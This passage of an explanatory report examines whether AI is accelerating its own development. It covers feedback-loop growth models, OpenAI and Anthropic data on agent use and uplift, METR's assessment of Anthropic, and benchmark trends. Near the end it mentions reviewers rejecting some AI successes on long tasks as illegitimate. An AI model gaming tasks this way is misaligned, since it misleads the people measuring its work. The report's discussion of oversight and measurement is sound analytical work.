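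In the indirect loop, capable AI raises output, output pays for larger training runs and more data, and these make the AI more capable even if algorithms don't improve. In the direct loop, output pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, so algorithms improve faster. If better AI had no effect on output, both economic terms would be zero and only the research loop would remain.

The formula makes strong assumptions. One is that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to output, so an economy that is 10 percent larger adds 10 percent more of each per year. Another is that neither past discoveries nor the indirect loop is strong enough to cause acceleration on its own. Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated the total, because five of the elasticities are new and there is little direct evidence of how strongly GDP responds to capabilities.

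### Two economies with almost the same total

Two economies could both satisfy the condition and look quite different, as an example with invented numbers shows. In both, the self-feedback elasticity is 0, the capability elasticity is 1, the training-compute and data elasticities add up to 1, and the experimental-compute and inference-compute elasticities add up to 0.5. The research elasticity is 1.1 in case A and 0.5 in case B, and the output elasticity is 0.02 in case A and 0.4 in case B.

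| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Research loop | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Indirect economic loop | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Direct economic loop | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **1.13** | **1.1** |
| Rise in the rate of algorithmic improvement after a 10% capability gain | 11% | 5% |
| Rise in output after the same gain | 0.2% | 4% |

The last two rows give the immediate effects, before anyone reinvests the extra output. In an economy the size of the United States' ($31 trillion), output would rise by about $60 billion a year in case A and $1.2 trillion in case B. Statisticians could easily miss the gain in case A, but the gain in case B is more than a normal year's growth. Inside the AI companies, case A would bring the larger change, with algorithms improving 11 percent faster.

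The contrast grows with the size of the capability gain. If capabilities double, algorithms improve 2.1 times as fast in case A, but output rises by only 1.4 percent. In case B, algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast and output rises by 32 percent.

If a government banned new data centres, and compute and data stopped growing, only the research loop would be left. In case A it totals 1.1, so progress would keep accelerating, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise its growth rate by about 7 percent. In case B it totals 0.5, and each doubling would cut the growth rate by about 29 percent. An analyst who studied only the research in case B would correctly find that the research loop was too weak to sustain itself, but might wrongly conclude that no takeoff was possible.

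The condition does not include timing. Case B could take much longer than case A despite the similar totals, because more of its feedback depends on customers, power stations and construction.

### Weak loops that reinforce each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to an economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the diminishing returns to new ideas.

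Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 1 percent improvement in software raises the rate of progress by 0.6 percent in software and 0.5 percent in chips, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips raises it by 0.6 percent in chips and 0.5 percent in software. Either technology would slow down if it advanced alone, because each 1 percent improvement would raise its own rate of progress by less than 1 percent. If both improve by 1 percent, each one's rate of progress rises by 1.1 percent, and they accelerate together. Erdil and Barnett's doubts about a loop confined to software therefore don't rule out a loop that also includes chip research.

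Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. Fully automated software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model became infinite. As with the software-only models, the infinity isn't a forecast. The more useful result is that economic and technological feedback can matter a great deal without AI first taking over a large share of ordinary jobs, so the simulation is closer to a research-first takeoff than to the sequence Erdil and Barnett expect. Bottlenecks don't reverse the result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

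### What GATE predicts

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the economic loop. Users choose the assumptions, and the model traces investment, compute, automation and output over time.

In GATE, money can buy chips or pay for research on better chips or better algorithms. Better algorithms make every existing chip more useful, whereas a better chip design helps only when someone buys the new chips. The model then divides compute between training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and inference, which mainly determines how many AI workers are available for those tasks. These workers raise output, and part of that output goes back into AI.

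Companies can make up for a smaller training run by running the model longer on each task, but only up to a limit. In one example from *GATE*, using 100 times as much inference on a task is equivalent to training with 10 times as much compute. Beyond that limit, harder tasks require a larger training run. Each additional chip also costs more the faster companies expand.

80,000 Hours describes GATE's default scenario, which starts when AI can do 10 percent of economically important tasks. Within five years, world output has doubled and is growing at 20 percent a year. After 15 years, output is 30 times its original level, growth has reached 50 percent a year and there are 500 billion AI workers. By Christiano's definition this is still a slow takeoff, because output doubles over a four-year interval before it doubles in a single year.

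Investment rises before most of the growth arrives. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a comparison of published forecasts, lists investment in compute in the GATE model at more than 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times the existing level. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the model's ideal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion. The figure is so large because workers worldwide are paid about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI under full automation. If all of it went to AI and there were no other costs, bringing full automation forward by six months would be worth $25 trillion.

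GATE calculates what a benevolent planner would do to give people the most consumption over time. It doesn't predict that anyone would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and nobody did. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute each stage of automation will need. Real investors have neither that knowledge nor the power to direct the whole economy. In an optional setting, the planner learns how much compute automation needs only as AI takes over more tasks. Even under that kind of uncertainty, more than a fifth of yearly output can go into AI, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*.

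GATE's dates are less reliable than its mechanism. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast discussion by sceptical economists, singled out the default scenario's 23 percent growth in world output in 2027. That growth depended on investment that didn't happen. GATE also omits shortages of training data, which makes automation arrive too early. Growth is too slow because the model leaves out AI's contribution to research outside AI. It also treats physical and mental tasks alike, although robots have lagged behind software.

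Forecasts of much lower growth usually assume a different kind of AI. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* lists an effect on growth of 30 percent for Epoch AI's model and 0.25 to 0.6 percent for a 2024 study from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. 80,000 Hours attributes the gap to most economists modelling AI as a tool that helps workers, while explosive growth follows from AI that replaces them. If so, we can't judge which model will be right later from ordinary growth during the years when AI is mainly a tool.

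### Why wages could go either way

GATE says that it can't represent wages, prices or interest rates, because a planner in the model allocates everything without markets. It considers only two extreme possibilities for people whose tasks AI takes over: all move smoothly into the remaining tasks, or all leave the labour force for good.

80,000 Hours expects wages to boom at first, because tasks that AI can't do become bottlenecks and the people who do them can charge more. If AI makes design and paperwork cheap, for example, a construction firm can take on more projects, but it has to compete for the extra electricians it needs. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a less favourable possibility in which data keeps improving AI. The bottleneck tasks then become the most attractive to automate next, and wages might stagnate.

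Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall in the longer run, because output grows rapidly while workers' share of it shrinks. Suppose that share falls from 60 percent to 15 percent. Total pay then drops by a quarter if output triples, but rises by a quarter if output grows fivefold. Wages therefore need not fall in an economy-first takeoff, and rising wages are at most weak evidence against one.

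### The expected sequence and its delays

The first sign would be growing sales of AI for ordinary work, such as office tasks and customer service, along with heavy spending on chips, power and data centres. The spending could come well before the sales that justify it. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still rely mostly on outside investors, who pay for compute because of what they expect AI to earn. An investment boom is therefore evidence of what investors believe, and becomes evidence of a working economic loop only when customers' payments start to cover the cost.

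Over the next few years, more employers would adopt AI and reorganise their work around it. Some occupations would shrink, wages might rise in others, and output per hour would grow faster. The waves of automation that Erdil and Barnett expect would come at this stage. GDP growth would pick up as these changes spread from one industry to the next.

The proceeds would pay for more data centres, and larger training runs would follow when those opened. Capabilities would rise faster than before, mainly because compute was growing faster, whereas in a research-first takeoff the main cause would be better algorithms. AI would do the whole of a top researcher's job only later. Even then, Erdil and Barnett expect science to speed up mostly because AI builds and runs the infrastructure that experiments need.

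Each round of growth and reinvestment can take years. Suppose that customers need two years to adopt a new model widely, that the next data centre takes two years to build, and that training and testing its first model takes six months. One round then lasts four and a half years, enough time for a research loop to complete 18 three-month rounds. In practice the stages overlap, and investors shorten the wait by paying for data centres in advance. 80,000 Hours gives a range of 5 to 20 years for a takeoff driven by chips and robots, compared with 3 to 12 months for a surge driven by algorithms.

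The long delays give opponents more chances to interrupt the process. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition ended at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Cancellations would do the most damage in an economy like case B, but they could also slow a research-first takeoff if researchers were short of compute for experiments.

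Economic growth could also come first, with automated AI research causing a capability surge later. 80,000 Hours considers it quite likely that progress will slow after 2028 as compute becomes harder to scale. In that scenario, AI remains unreliable at long projects but is useful enough to earn substantial revenue and attract more investment. Some time in the 2030s, developers overcome the last obstacles to automating AI research, and capabilities surge within months. Observers would see years of economic change beforehand, but this would give them little indication of when the surge would begin.

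## Signs inside AI companies

The earliest evidence of a research-first takeoff would come from inside the AI companies. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish some of this evidence, and both reported how much of their research work AI now does. Anthropic also let METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, spend eleven weeks examining its internal data. Among the published figures, the speed at which new models improve is much more useful for judging whether such a takeoff is under way than counts of agents or lines of code, which mostly measure how much AI the staff use.

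### Agent use and the share of code

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation in mid-August. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than the staff had worked. By August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a separate report, put the median for October at $2,400. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

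The median bill therefore roughly quadrupled in two months, probably without a fourfold speedup in research. An eight-hour agent run can produce a week's worth of human work or nothing. Researchers also use more AI when they set several agents on the same problem, or when an agent fails and they restart it. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its usage figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

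The share of code that AI writes has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

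Even if all the extra code were good, research output would grow less than code output. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day writing code and the other half on planning, meetings and reading results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else, a day's work takes 56 percent of a day, so the engineer is 1.8 times as productive. If coding took only a fifth of the day, the engineer is 1.2 times as productive.

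When AI makes coding easier, people also do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

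Counts of experiments measure research a little more directly. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, which would have raised the number anyway. OpenAI also found that posts fell in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. This is good evidence that agents have removed a real nuisance, but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

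### How much faster researchers work

Uplift is how many times as much work a person or team gets done with AI as without it. Most published estimates come from asking people. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Mythos Preview, a model they were using before its public release. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

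Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for the exact survey question and how long respondents had spent answering it. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI risk, also wanted Anthropic's senior staff to give their own estimates or say that the survey carried little weight. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

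Even honest respondents may answer the wrong question. In its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) separated speed uplift, the difference in how long tasks take, from value uplift, the difference in how much useful work gets done. Speed uplift can exceed value uplift because people take on extra tasks that AI is good at. It can also be lower, for example when AI makes possible better projects that nobody would have attempted before.

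Researchers can also run controlled trials, which don't rely on developers' opinions. They let developers use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and compare how long the tasks take with and without it. But developers who expect a lot of help from AI now avoid submitting the tasks it would help with most, and some of the keenest users don't take part at all. METR (2026) concluded that its own trial results probably understate the gain, and that this bias will grow as AI improves. Surveys tend to overstate the gain and trials tend to understate it, which leaves a wide range between them.

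By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger speedups from AI than before. In informal Slack polls described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), where staff voted with emoji, the average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their work roughly 12-fold. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. According to one researcher METR interviewed, staff now test many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to code. But a team may still have to wait weeks for a training run, even if it can set up the experiment in an afternoon.

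### From faster researchers to faster progress

Models would improve much less than 12 times as fast even if the 12-fold figure were right, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, and wrote in a personal capacity.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Faster researchers speed up only the improvement of algorithms. If algorithms and training compute each contributed half of past growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the growth of effective compute, because 1 + 1 has to become 1 + 3. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

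Improving algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, Cotra's simple model makes the rate of algorithmic improvement proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the uplift needed to double overall progress at roughly 4 to 9. The table applies the same reasoning to several levels of uplift, with algorithms contributing half of the original growth.

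| Uplift to researchers | Speed of algorithmic improvement | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

These effects appear when a speed-up begins. As it continues, faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute made up for this. To keep progress at the new pace, total research effort has to grow faster than hiring alone allows, so the uplift has to keep rising. Cotra guesses that after several months of doubled progress the uplift would have to be about 10, close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because a slightly different assumption changes the answer a lot. If the rate of improvement rises only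 with the cube root of labour, tripling the rate takes 27 times as much labour.

The kind of uplift matters too. Cotra has in mind the same researchers thinking, typing and reading ten times faster, which Redwood calls serial labour acceleration. Ten times as many researchers would do less than ten times as much useful research in a month, because they would duplicate each other's work and wait for one another. Redwood asked Anthropic to report its estimates as serial labour acceleration, so that outsiders could use them in a model of this kind.

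### Tasks completed unaided

Records of finished tasks depend less on anyone's impressions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main result of OpenAI's November report. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They completed 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent in writing the code that runs finished models for users.

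The overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of the tasks are monitoring and 60 percent involve the serving code. With the success rates above, agents complete 47 percent of all tasks. If researchers notice what agents are good at and reverse the proportions, agents complete 57 percent. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September report described a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs. But researchers were also handing over more complex tasks, which would lower the rate.

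For OpenAI's September figures, an AI system classified whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the result was uncertain. If agents fail more often on tasks whose outcome is hard to judge, leaving those tasks out makes the agents' success rate look too high. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Success on single tasks is also a poor guide to success on whole projects. Suppose a project takes four tasks in a row, agents have a 46 percent chance of completing each one without help, and any failure stops the project. Agents would finish fewer than 5 percent of such projects unaided. At the March rate, they would have finished about one in 360. Doubling the success rate on tasks makes agents 16 times as likely to finish a project unaided, but people still have to step in on nearly all projects.

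Anthropic's figures look higher, but they use a different definition. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended problems that staff gave it reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as successful only if the user did not have to correct the work. The mix of problems changes over time here too, as Anthropic acknowledges.

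A fixed test avoids that difficulty. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still gives correct results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task is a good example of the narrow capabilities that feed the research loop, because a computer can check every attempt within minutes. However, the task is small, and the model doesn't choose the goal.

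Anthropic has also tried more open-ended research. It had a group of AI agents work on a safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

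Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked Claude models for a better next step without showing them what happened afterwards. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments.

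### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Agents could do all of this without making models improve faster if the research stalls somewhere else. The pace of improvement is therefore the best evidence, but METR (2026) pointed out two drawbacks in July. The evidence arrives late, because a gain in capability shows up only once someone has trained the model. Observers also can't credit the gain to AI without estimating how much human researchers and extra compute contributed.

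METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to deal with both. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and test scores, including the scores of unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it worked entirely from records and interviews. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

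METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and what distribution of question difficulty to assume. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to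 benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR also drew on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

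AI was mostly helping people rather than working alone. METR found that, on its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

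Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld information that could help other developers go faster. Partway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

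METR's finding went further than Anthropic's public statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain, according to Brinsa. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in late September, and later one of about 1.7. Some outside experts had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times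 for the year.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold based on expected progress.

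### Other readings of the faster pace

A doubling in the rate of improvement can have causes other than AI doing the research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared Anthropic with OpenAI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for working through problems to a correct answer. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's scores showed a speedup of about the same size, but a year later. Anthropic's speedup could therefore be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, arriving late.

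This is a serious alternative because it shows that a lasting rise in the rate of improvement can happen without automated research. It also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, but METR's reasons for that conclusion are redacted, so an observer who relies on public data can't rule out the alternative.

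The shape of the change is also in dispute. A company that trains one unusually large model may see its scores jump once and then improve at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that this happened with Mythos. That is harder to believe given the unreleased models, whose scores kept rising quickly afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos plus a smaller increase in the rate, to 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well. Of these patterns, a faster rate after the jump fits automated research best, though it too might have another cause.

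### Whether the research loop sustains itself

METR's result doesn't by itself show a self-sustaining acceleration, because a company could double its pace once and then stop accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration. In their model, which measures capability in ECI points, this happens if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

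The 15 percent figure depends on how many points better algorithms add to the index. Suppose, for simplicity, that past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones, and that making algorithms 1 percent more efficient adds one fifteenth of a point. For efficiency to keep growing at the same percentage rate, research output then has to rise by 1 percent for each fifteenth of a point, or about 15 percent for a whole point. If the same efficiency gain added one ninth of a point, 9 percent would be enough.

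Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual return from the uplift that engineers report. A fourfold uplift over the 16 points gained since coding agents appeared is a compound return of about 9 percent a point, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. A return of 15 percent a point would have required about a ninefold uplift. Because of this shortfall, they judged that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though they did not rule out that it might soon.

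They published this in September, before METR's assessment, and later evidence allows a rough update. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's own estimate that its index was rising by about 29 points a year after late 2025, compared with 15.5 before. At that rate, the index would have risen about 17 points from March to October 2026, and 33 since coding agents appeared. The uplift that staff reported in polls rose from 4-fold to 12-fold over those seven months. A 12-fold uplift over 33 points is a return of about 8 percent per point, compounded. A return of 15 percent would require an uplift of about 100-fold.

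On these figures, the higher uplift doesn't bring the loop nearer to the threshold, because capabilities also rose a long way. Staff were much faster in October than in March, but each point on the index added no more to their speed than before. METR's finding makes a large uplift easier to believe, since by Cotra's reasoning it would take an uplift of about 10-fold to explain a doubling of progress, but the finding doesn't show that the return per point has risen.

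The calculation is very rough. Anthropic's index is on a different scale from the public ECI, so their points may not be equivalent. The March survey and the emoji polls asked different questions. If the true uplift was only 2 in March and really was 12 in October, the return over those months was about 11 percent per point, much closer to 15. The threshold also depends on the link between algorithms and capabilities. METR saw estimates of that link but could not publish them.

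The trend in the index scores is a separate check on whether the loop has passed the threshold. If it has, the scores should climb more and more steeply, whereas a one-time doubling of the pace would produce a straight line that becomes twice as steep at one point. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's scores since late 2025 look roughly straight, though the data are sparse. One year is too short to tell a straight line from a gentle upward curve. The company's staff and compute were also growing, so even a curve would not prove that AI could sustain the acceleration alone.

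### What outsiders can't see, and what companies could report

METR's assessment gave outsiders a rare look at models that a company was using but had not released. But it covered one company over one period, and readers saw the conclusion but not most of the evidence.

Companies have a real reason for secrecy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other laboratories how to go faster. If that is true, publishing everything could hasten the acceleration that the public wants to be warned about. But this is a stronger reason to withhold a description of how an algorithm works than a figure for how fast algorithms are improving.

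Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish three kinds of figure that they think are feasible to share. The most useful would be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, because running more agents or writing more code raises it only if the algorithms get better. The other two are how research spending is split between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Chan and colleagues' proposal for reporting how companies divide their compute would supply some of this information. A company that moved chips from serving customers to running AI researchers would be showing, at some cost to itself, that it expected those AI researchers to be productive.

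METR has recommended larger staff surveys with finer answer options, along with measures that give earlier warning. OpenAI's November report already covers more than counts of code and experiments. It also includes where researchers spend their time, what agents cost compared with staff, and the company's own version of the ECI. OpenAI has also called for itself and other companies to be legally required to track publicly how far they have automated their research.

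A duty to report would leave open who may see the sensitive parts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether its conclusions depended on it, but it couldn't overrule the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic instead, and Mowshowitz argues that legislators should ask for the full assessment. Legislators could then examine the estimates of algorithmic progress and the evidence about bottlenecks without revealing either to a rival company.

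## What public tests of AI capability can show

Anyone with access to a released model can test it, so public tests depend much less on what a company chooses to disclose. In a research-first takeoff, these tests would show new models improving faster than the earlier trend, first on tasks that a computer can check. In an economy-first takeoff, they would show models getting much better at ordinary paid work before the overall trend steepened.

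### One scale for many tests

Most individual tests stop being useful too quickly to show a trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so scores have little room to rise, and the test is called saturated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measures saturation by the spread of scores among models of about the same date. When the spread approaches zero, the test no longer separates better models from worse ones, and researchers have to switch to a harder test with a different scale.

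The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. The slope, α, is high when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly once models are capable enough to do them.

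If α is 2, for example, a model half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73 percent. A model one unit better scores 95 percent, and a model one unit better again scores 99 percent. The two improvements are the same size, but the second adds only 4 points to the score. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks.

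A single score leaves out much about a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. They also think their set of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The score's units are arbitrary, so a ten-point gain at one level may be harder to achieve, or more useful, than the same gain at another.

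### Detecting a faster trend

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one bend to the scores of models that were the best available at release, estimating the date of the bend from the data. They counted an acceleration if the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before it. In simulations where the rate of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months, provided the scores were only moderately noisy. But it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

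That is a high rate of false alarms. Suppose progress doubles in 20 of 100 periods and the method catches all 20. It will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only about 40 percent of its alarms will be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation.

On real data, the method found that the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This is an increase by a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold. Ho and colleagues connect the faster pace with reasoning models, although the first of these came out some months after the estimated date.

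The result also depends on the baseline year. If the pace of progress rose by 50 percent every year, an analyst who compared each year with the one before would always get a ratio of 1.5 and would never reach a threshold of two. An analyst who compared each year with the first would get 2.25 by the third year, which passes the threshold.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the ECI, against the previous record of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but that it is one data point. Epoch AI had just changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Under the new method, GPT-6 Astra has a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. If we can't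 be sure which of two leading models is better, we should be cautious about a slope that depends on the last two or three.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure has a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and works out how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model works for 12 hours or can do whatever an employee does in that time.

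GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, GPT-5 about 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about 12 hours. METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Its more recent estimate for models since 2023 is a doubling every 129 days, or about sevenfold growth a year, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 95 percent interval is 104 to 158 days, or about 11-fold to fivefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that the pace will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of AI companies' computing power, since that share can't keep growing.

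When a model completes many of the hardest tasks, the data no longer put a firm upper limit on its time horizon. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, though the hardest tasks took people only about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, which was about 14.5 hours before a correction, to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. According to Metavert, reviewers also rejected at least 16 percent of successes on long tasks as illegitimate.

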